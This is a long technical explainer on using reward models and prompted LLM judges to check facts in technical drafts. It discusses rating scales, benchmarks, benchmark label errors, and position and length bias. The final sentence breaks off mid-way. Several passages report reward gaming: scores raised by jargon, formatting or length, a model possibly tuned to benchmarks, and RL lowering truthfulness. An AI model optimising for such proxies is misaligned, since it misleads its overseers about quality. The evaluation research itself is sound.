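Unlike a judge with a search tool, a reward model can't answer "cannot tell" when it has no evidence. It scores every draft, even one about packet loss in a test nobody else has seen. Sorting large numbers of drafts by these scores takes little compute, but a high "correctness" score is weak evidence that a technical text contains no false statements.

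### Where the five scores come from

Two reward models that NVIDIA trained in 2024 are old by now, but their documentation is detailed enough to show how such scores arise and what they mean. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected human ratings of 21,362 responses and trained both models on them, one from Llama 3 70B and the other from NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company used the larger model.

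A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents its state at each token as a long list of numbers. Normally its final stage converts that list into a prediction of the next token. NVIDIA replaced the final stage with a linear layer, which takes the list $\mathbf{h}$ at the end of the response and turns it into five scores:

$$\hat{a}_k = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{h} \qquad (k = 1, \dots, 5)$$

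In the 340B model, $\mathbf{h}$ has 18,432 entries, and each score is a weighted sum of them. The five attributes are those of the original HelpSteer (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), on the same scale from 0 to 4. Training reduced the squared difference between these scores and the human ratings $a_k$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{k=1}^{5} (\hat{a}_k - a_k)^2$$

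The reward model produces its scores in a single pass, without looking anything up or writing a critique. So a wrong window size in a draft about TCP can lower the correctness score only if the model learned something about the right size in training.

Squared error also makes middling scores ambiguous. When a model can't tell two kinds of response apart, it minimises its expected squared error by giving both their average rating. Suppose raters gave 4 to two thirds of the confident answers about obscure protocols and 1 to the rest. A model that couldn't distinguish them would minimise its error by scoring them all 3.0. So a score of 3.0 may mean that a draft is fairly good, or that the model can't tell good drafts from bad ones on that subject.

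Most other reward models learn from pairs of responses instead of ratings. They usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. Wang and colleagues point out that a response that scores 4 on one request is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. A model trained on ratings uses one scale across requests, so it is more reasonable to apply the same threshold to all of them.

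### What raters meant by "correctness"

The model imitates its raters, so their instructions define its scores. As in the original HelpSteer, correctness covered both accuracy and completeness. In shortened form, the scale was:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | Completely correct, with no necessary detail missing |
| 3 | Mostly accurate, with a little missing but nothing false or misleading |
| 2 | A mix of correct and incorrect information, perhaps with details missing |
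| 1 | Some correct elements, but mostly wrong or incomplete |
| 0 | Completely incorrect, or the task not attempted |

A rater who applied this scale strictly would give any draft with a false claim at most a 2, but could give a short answer containing only true statements a 1 for being mostly incomplete. Even a rater who knew all the relevant facts could therefore score a partly false draft above a true one.

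The raters also had separate boxes to tick for "contains incorrect information" and "key information is missing". These would have been more useful for fact checking than the combined score, but the reward model's five outputs don't include them. The guidelines also told raters to choose "Not confident/Unsure" when they couldn't verify key information, but the outputs don't include confidence either.

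About 1,000 people in the United States did the rating through the contractor Scale AI. They weren't expected to know how to program, so Wang and colleagues filtered out prompts that contained code and instructed raters to skip any remaining prompts that required writing or understanding non-trivial code. They kept conceptual questions about computing, such as how Python differs from C++. They would probably have kept a question about TCP too, even if the rater knew nothing about networks.

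More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. The average prompt was 712 characters, compared with 2,491 in the original HelpSteer, whose prompts included documents to summarise or answer questions about. A builder can paste an RFC passage into the request to give the reward model some evidence, but this training data contained few examples of checking an answer against a long source.

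The other attributes have little to do with whether a response is true. Coherence measures whether a response is clear and doesn't contradict itself. Complexity ranges from language a child could follow to expert vocabulary, and verbosity measures length relative to what the request called for. In one example from the guidelines, the user asks whether a paragraph about a song contains religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for both correctness and helpfulness. "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 4 for correctness but 3 for helpfulness.

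### How far the raters agreed

At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, in which a disagreement between ratings of 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

| Attribute | At first | After clearer guidelines and quality checks | After final filtering |
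|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The improvement came partly from better instructions on unclear cases and partly from discarding ratings that disagreed. The team kept only the three ratings that agreed best, removed raters who often differed from the others, and dropped about 10% of the samples, whose helpfulness ratings were still too far apart. In total, the team and its contractor excluded about half of all ratings.

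Dropping outlying ratings is a sensible way to get consistent training data, but it can remove expert knowledge. If four people accept a fluent answer about TCP and a network engineer gives it a 1 for a false claim about the checksum, the engineer's rating is dropped. The final kappa of 0.79 shows that the remaining raters gave similar scores, but those scores could still be wrong.

### Two scores that measure almost the same thing

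In the final data, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.943, up from 0.853 in the original HelpSteer. Helpfulness correlated less with coherence (0.498), complexity (0.181) and verbosity (0.060).

Squaring 0.943 gives 0.89, so helpfulness accounts for 89% of the variation in correctness. The correctness ratings had a standard deviation of 1.27, which leaves a typical error of

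$$1.27 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.943^2} \approx 0.42$$

when predicting correctness from helpfulness. Some of that remainder must be rating noise. Correctness therefore adds very little to what the helpfulness score already shows, and two high scores shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

Wang and colleagues attribute the high correlation to nearly all the responses being coherent, so that differences in helpfulness came mainly from factual accuracy. That may be partly right. The definitions also overlap, since an incomplete answer loses marks on both scales, and raters who can't check the facts may base the correctness score on a good overall impression. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the correlation alone. The last one is the most worrying for technical text, because that is where raters are least able to check the facts.

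A builder could still send a draft for closer checking when its correctness score is a full point below its helpfulness score. Such a gap is very unusual, because the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.43, calculated from the published figures. However, the gap has no proven link to factual errors.

### How a false draft can win

To get a single number, a builder multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. For the 70B model, Wang and colleagues give weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity.

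Suppose the request is to explain TCP's header, window and checksum. Draft A covers everything in detail but gives the largest unscaled window as 32,767 bytes and calls the checksum optional. Draft B consists of two short, true sentences about the header and the order of delivery. The scores below are invented, but plausible for a model that misses the errors in A:

| Attribute | Weight | Draft A: full but false | Draft B: short but true |
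|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **6.84** | **5.88** |

Draft A wins by 0.96. If the model detected the errors and lowered only A's correctness score, to 2.0, the drafts would tie. A's helpfulness score would probably fall too, and B would win. But B would still have a low correctness score because it leaves out the window and the checksum.

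The weight on complexity is a particular problem for technical text. Raising complexity from 2 to 4, which means moving from ordinary language to an expert's vocabulary, adds 1.1 to the total, as much as raising correctness by nearly 1.4 points. A reviser could therefore raise the total by adding jargon.

Wang and colleagues chose these weights by searching for the ones that worked best on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The weights were not meant for checking facts. The 70B model's reported score of 88.8% is from the same benchmark, so it is probably slightly too high. For training other models, they dropped complexity and verbosity and kept the first three weights.

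Training on this shorter sum raised the score without reliably improving truthfulness. The team started from a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 70B that scored 0.603 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Reinforcement learning on the sum raised its MT-Bench score from 7.96 to 8.13 but lowered its TruthfulQA score to 0.563. The team suspects that the model got worse at multiple-choice questions in general, which its training prompts seldom included. Another training method, which used the reward model to pick the best and worst of ten responses, reached 0.633 on TruthfulQA, but most of that gain came from an earlier stage that used the human ratings directly. Training with the reward model therefore doesn't always make a language model less truthful, but including a correctness score in the reward did not prevent the drop under reinforcement learning.

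### Thresholds for synthetic data

Developers often use reward models to filter text that other models write. To train its chatbot, NVIDIA generated three-turn conversations, scored them with the 340B reward model and dropped those below a threshold. The report doesn't give the threshold. Synthetic data made up over 98% of what the company used at this stage of training, so filtering by hand would have been impractical.

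The same report describes a better method for tasks with a definite answer. To make pairs of good and bad responses to mathematics problems, NVIDIA compared the responses with the known answer. For instructions that a program could check, it ran the program. It used the reward model for requests without an objective answer. For a technical draft, lookups and calculations should likewise come before any score.

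A threshold may have little to do with facts. *A Lightweight Pipeline for Rewards-Guided Synthetic Text Generation Using NeMo and RAPIDS*, for example, includes code that paraphrases legal questions and answers and filters the results with a later NVIDIA reward model, which gives one overall score. In the original dataset, the raw scores ran from −34.75 to −5.125. The code rescales this range to run from −1 to 1 and by default keeps everything at 0 or above. That cutoff corresponds to a raw score of about −19.9, halfway between the lowest and highest scores, so a single very bad text in the original data could have moved it.

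The reward model in this pipeline receives the new question and the paraphrased answer, but not the original answer. It therefore can't detect that a paraphrase has changed a fact unless it can recognize the new version as wrong without the original. The instructions also require each paraphrase to be shorter than the original, which makes it easier to lose a phrase like "at least". The paper recommends percentile-based thresholds for anyone who uses a different reward model. These account for different score ranges, but keeping the top half of a batch doesn't show how many of the statements in that half are true.

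A threshold can remove many drafts while only slightly reducing the share that contain errors. Suppose 300 of 1,000 drafts contain a false claim, and the threshold keeps 60% of those and 80% of the others. The filtered set then has 180 drafts with a false claim and 560 without, so the share with a false claim falls from 30% to 24%. The builder has also thrown away 140 drafts without one. Finding the real percentages requires scoring a sample of drafts whose errors are already known.

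### Asking a judge for the same five scores

A builder could instead put the five definitions in a prompt and ask an ordinary language model for the scores. The builder can then change the definitions, for example by limiting correctness to accuracy and scoring completeness separately. The prompt can also include the relevant RFC, ask the judge to quote any words it marks as false, and allow the answer "cannot tell". Changing the definition of correctness used by a trained reward model would require new ratings and more training.

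In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), language models prompted to rate four responses to the same request separately, on a scale from 1 to 10, often gave several of them the same rating. A trained reward model outputs decimals, so it rarely has this problem, though the extra digits may carry no information about facts. Defining criteria separately also doesn't guarantee that a judge will score them independently. The judges that Feuer and colleagues tested ranked models almost identically on most pairs of criteria.

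NVIDIA compared its reward model with a prompted judge on Chat-Hard, the part of RewardBench where the two responses are hard to tell apart. The reward model was right 87% of the time and the judge 54%, barely better than chance. NVIDIA switched to the reward model for its later data. But other prompted models did much better on the same test, with GPT-4 versions at 74% to 75% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 81%, so the 54% reflects the judge NVIDIA had been using more than it reflects prompting in general. The test also measured overall quality and didn't require either system to find a false claim.

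The prompted judge is the better choice for checking a technical draft because you can verify its critiques. The reward model makes more sense when you have thousands of drafts to sort and nobody will read most of the critiques.

### How well reward models recognise factual errors

The Factuality subset of RewardBench 2 directly tests whether a reward model can pick out an accurate response. It contains 475 requests that people had sent to chatbots, each with one accurate response and three inaccurate ones. The model passes if it gives the accurate response the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

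Malik and colleagues built the section in these steps:

1. Several language models answered each request, either normally or with an instruction to include subtle factual errors.
2. GPT-4o labelled each response as accurate or inaccurate.
3. The team combined one accurate response with three inaccurate ones.
4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of the four. If it disagreed with GPT-4o, the team removed the item, which eliminated about 30%.

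The team spot-checked the results, but the labels mostly record what two language models agreed on, including any mistakes they shared.

The table shows some of the 2025 results, in percent. The judges received prompts, while the reward models output a score directly.

| Model | Type | Factuality | Average of all six sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen 2.5 72B) | Judge | 87.2 | 82.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Reward model | 84.6 | 84.1 |
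| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Malik and colleagues' own (Llama 3.1 70B) | Reward model | 81.3 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 75.5 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge | 67.4 | 77.7 |

These are respectable scores, since one wrong response with a higher score is enough to fail an item. A builder shouldn't choose a model by its average, because Gemini 2.5 Flash has a slightly higher average than Claude Opus 4 but is 15 points worse on factuality. A judge has the best factuality score and a small reward model has the second best, so neither type has a clear advantage. Developers have since moved towards generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they score. Current systems are probably more accurate than those in the table, but the test is easier than real checking for them too, for the same reasons.

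One of these is the source of the errors. When Malik and colleagues built versions of the section from different kinds of inaccurate response, the version with only natural errors was the hardest for reward models. There weren't enough natural errors, so the final version also includes a somewhat larger number of induced ones. Some of the false answers are also easy to reject. One response about cricket mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting a six, which a reader can doubt without knowing the rules. An error such as a window limit of 32,767 bytes is much more plausible. The scores therefore probably overstate how well these models would do on the mistakes in a real draft, just as planted errors overstated how well the newspaper checker would do.

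The task also only compares responses with each other. A reward model passes if it gives the accurate response 3.01 and the others 3.00. It doesn't have to score accurate responses above a fixed threshold or detect when every draft is wrong. Knowing that the model ranks sets of four correctly 85% of the time therefore does little to help someone interpret a score of 3.2 on a single draft.

Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five small base models on two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork. Factuality scores were 8 to 13 points higher with Tulu, although Skywork worked better for safety and for staying on topic. But GPT-4o supplied the preferences in the Tulu data and also labelled the Factuality section, so some of Tulu's advantage may come from learning GPT-4o's opinions, including its mistakes.

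The benchmark's average score predicts how well a reward model chooses among 16 answers to questions from other tests, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 models. The Factuality section was the best predictor. The correlation was weaker for PopQA, which asks for specific facts about people and places and is the test most like looking up a window size.

### When style outweighs a wrong fact

A reward model may give a false response a higher score because it looks better. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The model gave 4.48 to a sentence that correctly described Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a phrase about the "paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66.

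To test this, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect responses to the same requests. For general questions, they used a long series of example prompts to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked that the errors were there. For mathematics and code, they had GPT-4o attempt each problem several times, then used known answers or test programs to pick a correct attempt and an incorrect one. They then had GPT-4o produce short, detailed, and detailed Markdown versions of each response, the last with formatting such as headings and lists.

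This allows nine comparisons for each request. The correct response is more elaborate in style than the incorrect one in the easy comparisons, matches it in the normal ones, and is less elaborate in the hard ones. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time at every level.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1 8B) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |

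The content was the same in all three columns, so style caused the drop from left to right. The drop is smaller for NVIDIA's model, which fits HelpSteer's aim of separating length from quality. But that model is also about 40 times larger, so its size may be the reason. Even when the styles matched, it chose the wrong response more than a quarter of the time.

The correctness score itself did little better in technical subjects. Liu and colleagues plotted correctness against verbosity for short and detailed responses. If the two scores had been independent, right answers would have had higher correctness scores at any length. This held only for safety, where the right response refuses a harmful request and the wrong one complies. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, and the model's overall accuracy was only about 60% in both. The low accuracy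 in code is not surprising, because the model's raters had skipped almost every prompt that required code.

### Errors in the benchmarks

The labels in these tests also contain mistakes. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for these mistakes in seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 (which Land had also worked on) and RM-Bench. They used the answers of 114 models, six of them reward models, to nearly 21,000 questions.

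Item response theory comes from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test taker and the properties of each question at the same time. In the version that Land and Bikel used, the probability that model $m$ agrees with the official answer to question $i$ is

$$P_{im} = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\, \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. $c_i$ is the success rate of a very weak model, and $d_i$ is the success rate of an extremely strong one.

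Stronger models agree with the official answer more often when a question is sound, with $d_i$ close to 1, and less often when the official answer is wrong. Land and Bikel therefore fitted the formula to each question twice, once with $d_i = 1$ and once with $d_i = 0$, and flagged the question if $d_i = 0$ fitted the answers better. This flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those they could analyse.

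GPT-5.4 then reviewed the arguments that strong models had given on each side. It judged that 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. No person checked most of these verdicts, and a false belief shared by all the strong models would look the same as a labelling error. So the flagged questions are best treated as a list for people to review.

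Some of the errors are obvious. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the answer labeled as better falsely claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, while the rejected answer gives ordinary advice about hierarchy and formal titles. To be marked correct on this item, a reward model has to score the answer with the false claim higher.

The audit flagged 37 of 380 questions (about 10%) in the Factuality section of RewardBench 2, so a perfect fact checker might score not much above 90%. The gap between the two best models in the table is 2.6 points, or about 12 questions. This is too small to matter, because far more questions than that have doubtful labels.

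The audit flagged an even larger share, 32%, of RM-Bench's hard comparisons on general questions. Many of these pair a very short correct answer with a detailed one that contains an error. The audit's judges had instructions to consider helpfulness and level of detail as well as accuracy, so they may reasonably have preferred the longer answer overall. The official label could still be right for someone who cares only about false statements. The poor results on these comparisons are therefore partly a disagreement about what a good answer is, and a builder needs to know about that disagreement before using the score to check facts.

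### Preference, facts and one unusual model

Land and Bikel used the same data to find where reward models are relatively strong. They held the properties of the questions fixed, estimated each model's ability separately on each part of each benchmark, and compared it with the model's own average. Reward models did better than their average on tests of preference, especially RewardBench 2, and worse on multiple-choice mathematics with known answers. The difference was typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, measured across models.

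This modestly supports the view that reward models are better at recognising preferred answers than correct ones. The format may explain part of the result, because a reward model has to score each multiple-choice option as if it were a chatbot's reply, which is unlike anything in its usual training. School mathematics also requires a different skill from knowing which RFC is in force.

Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B), which has the highest average in the table of RewardBench 2 results, agreed with the official answer on 78% of the flagged preference questions, compared with 38% for the other reward models. A model that is good at the task should tend to disagree with wrong labels, so this suggests that Skywork's model learned something specific to the benchmarks. Its 40 million training pairs came from public collections that may overlap with the test questions, or its developers may have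 unintentionally tuned it to the tests. Skywork hasn't released the data, so Land and Bikel couldn't check. The model's benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence that it is good at recognising factual errors, although it may be.

### Test the scores on small edits

Because a public benchmark can mislead in so many ways, a builder should test a reward model on the kind of text it will score. Planted errors work here as they do for judges: the builder compares the correctness scores before and after each change to a verified passage. For TCP, the changes might be:

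| Change to a true passage | What the correctness score should do |
|---|---|
| "65,535 bytes" becomes "32,767 bytes" | Fall clearly |
| "At least 20 bytes" becomes "20 bytes" | Fall |
| A true sentence is missing | Perhaps fall, because the score includes completeness |
| Headings and bullet points appear | Stay the same |
| Technical terms replace plain words of the same meaning | Stay the same, while complexity rises |

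The last two changes show how much the score moves for reasons unrelated to facts. A false number should lower the score by clearly more than that in most of the passages. If the score falls by 0.01 for a wrong number and rises by 0.19 for an extra phrase, as it did for Schrödinger's cat, the builder should leave the score out of the factual check. A score that responds to wrong numbers but not to lost qualifiers can still help decide which drafts a judge should check first.

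## Remove the effects of order and length

Extra words and formatting can influence both language model judges and reward models. A judge may also change its verdict when two drafts swap places. Order effects are easy to measure and fairly easy to correct, but length effects are harder to handle because a longer technical text often contains more information.

### Judge each pair in both orders

To measure position bias, a builder has the judge compare two drafts twice, swapping their order the second time. If the judge picks the same draft both times, its verdict is consistent. If it picks a different draft after the swap, its verdict depends on the order.

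Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs in both orders, and the builder already knows which draft in each pair is more accurate.

| Result over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same draft both times, and right | 140 |
| Same draft both times, but wrong | 29 |
| First slot both times | 26 |
| Second slot both times | 5 |

A locked verdict is right in one order and wrong in the other. The average accuracy of a single order is therefore

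$$\frac{140 + 31/2}{200} \approx 78\%$$

The 169 consistent verdicts are right 83% of the time, but 31 pairs are left undecided. If the builder settles those by tossing a coin, the overall accuracy falls back to 78%, so the second run doesn't make the judge more accurate. It does identify the verdicts that depend on order, and the builder can then check those drafts against the source, but it doesn't detect the 29 consistent mistakes.

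The arrangement of a test set also affects the judge's score. In a single order, this judge would get 166 of 200 right if the more accurate draft always came first, but only 145 if it always came second.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measures position bias as $|P(\text{first}) - 0.5|$, where $P(\text{first})$ is the share of verdicts that go to the first slot. In the example, 221 of the 400 verdicts go to the first slot, so the bias is about 0.05. If 15 pairs had locked to the first slot and 16 to the second, the bias would be almost zero, but 31 pairs would still be undecided, so it is better to report the two counts separately.

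Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal position bias. Of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the strongest position bias, at 0.192 and 0.125. Both had a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95, so they gave nearly the same verdicts each time.

### How often order changes the verdict

The most detailed recent figures come from *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark of 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages. For each pair, a human annotator recorded which answer was more truthful, or that the two were equal, and did the same for four other criteria. Twelve judges then compared the pairs in both orders.

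On truthfulness, 61.9% of the judges' verdicts stayed the same after the swap. Another 13.1% locked to the first slot and 2.4% to the second. The remaining 22.6% changed to or from a tie, so they were unstable without being locked. The averages over all five criteria differ greatly between judges:

| Judge | Consistent | First-slot lock | Second-slot lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
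| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.1% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 22.1% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.1% | 45.7% | 3.5% |

Qwen3-32B has almost no net preference for either slot, yet nearly a third of its verdicts changed. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, but not all newer models are better. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4.

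The preference for the first slot also varied by language. Mikhailov and colleagues scored each verdict +1 for the first slot, −1 for the second and 0 for a tie. The averages were +0.20 to +0.21 in English, Norwegian and Spanish, but +0.07 to +0.09 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. Language may not be the cause, because the English part had more instructions and its answers came from older models. Still, a builder who has tested a judge only on English drafts should test it again before using it in another language.

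The direction of the bias can depend on the material. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first slot in that benchmark but the second on a collection of news summaries. There, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 329 cases in which the model's verdict depended on order, and in 273 of them it chose the second slot both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 908 such cases. A fixed correction, such as subtracting a little from the first draft's score, could therefore make the bias worse.

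Order has the most influence when the two answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons behind most measured inconsistency are often the ones that matter least for ranking systems. Such comparisons can matter more for fact-checking. For example, two descriptions of TCP may be identical except that one gives the window limit as 65,535 bytes and the other as 32,767. If a judge misses this difference, it will treat the drafts as equally good, and their order may determine which one it picks.

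Long drafts can be especially difficult to judge independently of order. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini picked the same position (first or second) in both orders for 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset. Choosing at random would give the same position twice for about half of the pairs.

### Order when there is only one draft

A judge that scores a single draft still reads a list of possible scores, and their order can affect its choice. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* with six open models and a five-point scale. They rearranged the list ten times so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge unaffected by order would pick each position 20% of the time.

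On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last score in the list 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often than the last (27.8% to 16.8%), while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. The order effect persisted with only two options, and for most judges it was weakest with three or five. A builder who asks for "true or false" should therefore also try "false or true" on claims whose answers are known.

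The order of criteria in a prompt also shifts the scores and can change which draft wins, which is another reason to be careful with batched criteria. In the same study, reordering the score options alone changed the top-ranked answer for 15% to 41% of prompts.

Averaging over several orders mainly helps judges with a strong bias. Xu and colleagues compared ten runs in balanced orders with ten runs in one fixed order. The balanced orders raised the correlation with human ratings of summaries by 0.083 for GPT-OSS-20B but by only 0.018 for GPT-OSS-120B. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85%. The human ratings covered stories and summaries, so the gain for factual checking may differ.

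*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends simpler changes to the prompt, such as listing scores from high to low or labelling them with letters. These may work for a particular judge, but no single layout suits every model because the direction of the bias varies too much between them. The paper also suggests supplying a reference answer that deserves full marks, but any sample answer is risky for open-ended explanations.

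None of these experiments varied where an error appeared in a long draft. A builder can test whether position matters by planting the same false sentence near the beginning, middle and end of otherwise identical drafts. If the judge finds it less often in one place, checking the draft section by section or claim by claim is a sensible remedy.

### Longer answers win too often

Pairs that people rate as equal help detect length bias, because a judge that ignored length would pick the longer answer about half the time. Mikhailov and colleagues found that when people rated a pair as equal and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. For truthfulness alone, the figure was 69.4%. It ranged by language from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

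The gap between judges and people was largest when the lengths were very different. On overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer about equally often when the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did.

This doesn't prove that length caused the choices, because longer answers also differ in content. The human labels are also imperfect. One annotator labelled each pair and another person reviewed it, and the project excluded examples that required extensive fact-checking or expertise. The annotator may have missed an error in some of the pairs that tied on truthfulness.

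Norman and colleagues got a very different result on MT-Bench, where the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They used a single prompt and did not compare their results with how often people chose the longer answer. People preferred the longer answer in about 60% of the PRIMEAPE comparisons, so even an unbiased judge would show some correlation with length on that data. The near-zero correlation on MT-Bench may be due more to the dataset or the calculation than to the judges.

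Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, changed length deliberately. A language model shortened the better answer in each pair and lengthened the worse one, and a stronger model confirmed that the better answer was still better. Zhou's team then calculated how many correct verdicts the rewriting had overturned:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{verdicts right before and wrong after}}{\text{verdicts right before}}$$

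The flip rate for length was 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 23% for DeepSeek-R1, 31% for o4-mini and 41% for Qwen3-8B. Reward models ranged from 13% to 38%. It is hard to make an answer longer without adding content, so some of these flips may be reasonable. But the judges differ widely, and a builder can run the same test on technical passages.

### Correct a win rate for length

The best-known statistical correction for length is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval used GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and a model's win rate depended heavily on how much it wrote. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* tested the baseline model against its own standard answers. The model won 22.9% of the comparisons when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

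Their remedy was to estimate what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. They fitted this regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is how much better model $m$ is than the baseline $b$. In the middle term, $\ell_m - \ell_b$ is the difference in length, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The $\tanh$ function levels off, so the thousandth extra word matters less than the tenth. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. To get the corrected win rate, Dubois's team set the length term to zero and averaged the probabilities over all the instructions.

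Suppose two models are equally good, $\phi$ is 0.6, and one model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is then $0.6 \times \tanh(1) \approx 0.46$, which gives the longer answer a 61% chance of winning. With the term set to zero, the chance is 50%.

The correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation with the human votes in Chatbot Arena, which record preferences, not accuracy, from 0.94 to 0.98.

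Developers could still influence the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the length it asked for. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate can be wrong if a model never writes both short and long answers, because the regression then can't separate the effect of length from the model's quality. Dubois's team anticipated that developers might also cut off a model's bad answers so that the regression would attribute their low scores to length, and limited the size of $\phi$ to prevent this.

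This method is suitable for comparing two generators or two prompts over hundreds of requests, but it can't show whether length affected the judge's verdict on a single draft.

### Technical length is partly legitimate

The regression removes the average effect of length, including any part that comes from useful content. That can be a serious loss for technical text. An explanation of TCP that covers the header, window and checksum has to be longer than one that covers only the header.

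Each extra claim is also another chance to be wrong. If every claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, the totals look like this:

| Claims in the draft | Expected true claims | Expected false claims | Chance of no false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 30 | 28.5 | 1.5 | 21% |

The two drafts are equally accurate per claim, so a judge that counts errors will rate the short one higher, while a judge that counts true statements will rate the long one higher. Neither judge is biased, but they measure different things, and the builder has to decide which matters for the document.

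No single penalty for length suits every kind of text. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, compared the qualities of 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 sources. In one source, the more verbose answer tended to be preferred, while in another it tended to be rejected.

One practical way to reduce the effect of length is to specify a length in the request and compare only drafts that meet it, since those drafts will be similar in length. The limit should leave room for qualifiers such as "at least".

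### Rewards that credit filler

Training against a factual score can also change how much a model writes. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (October 2026) replicated five training methods meant to make models more factual. They applied each method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models the same way. No method gave a substantial gain over the original model, and the team concluded that the methods mostly rewarded length, format or brevity.

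One of the methods, FactGRPO, used this reward:

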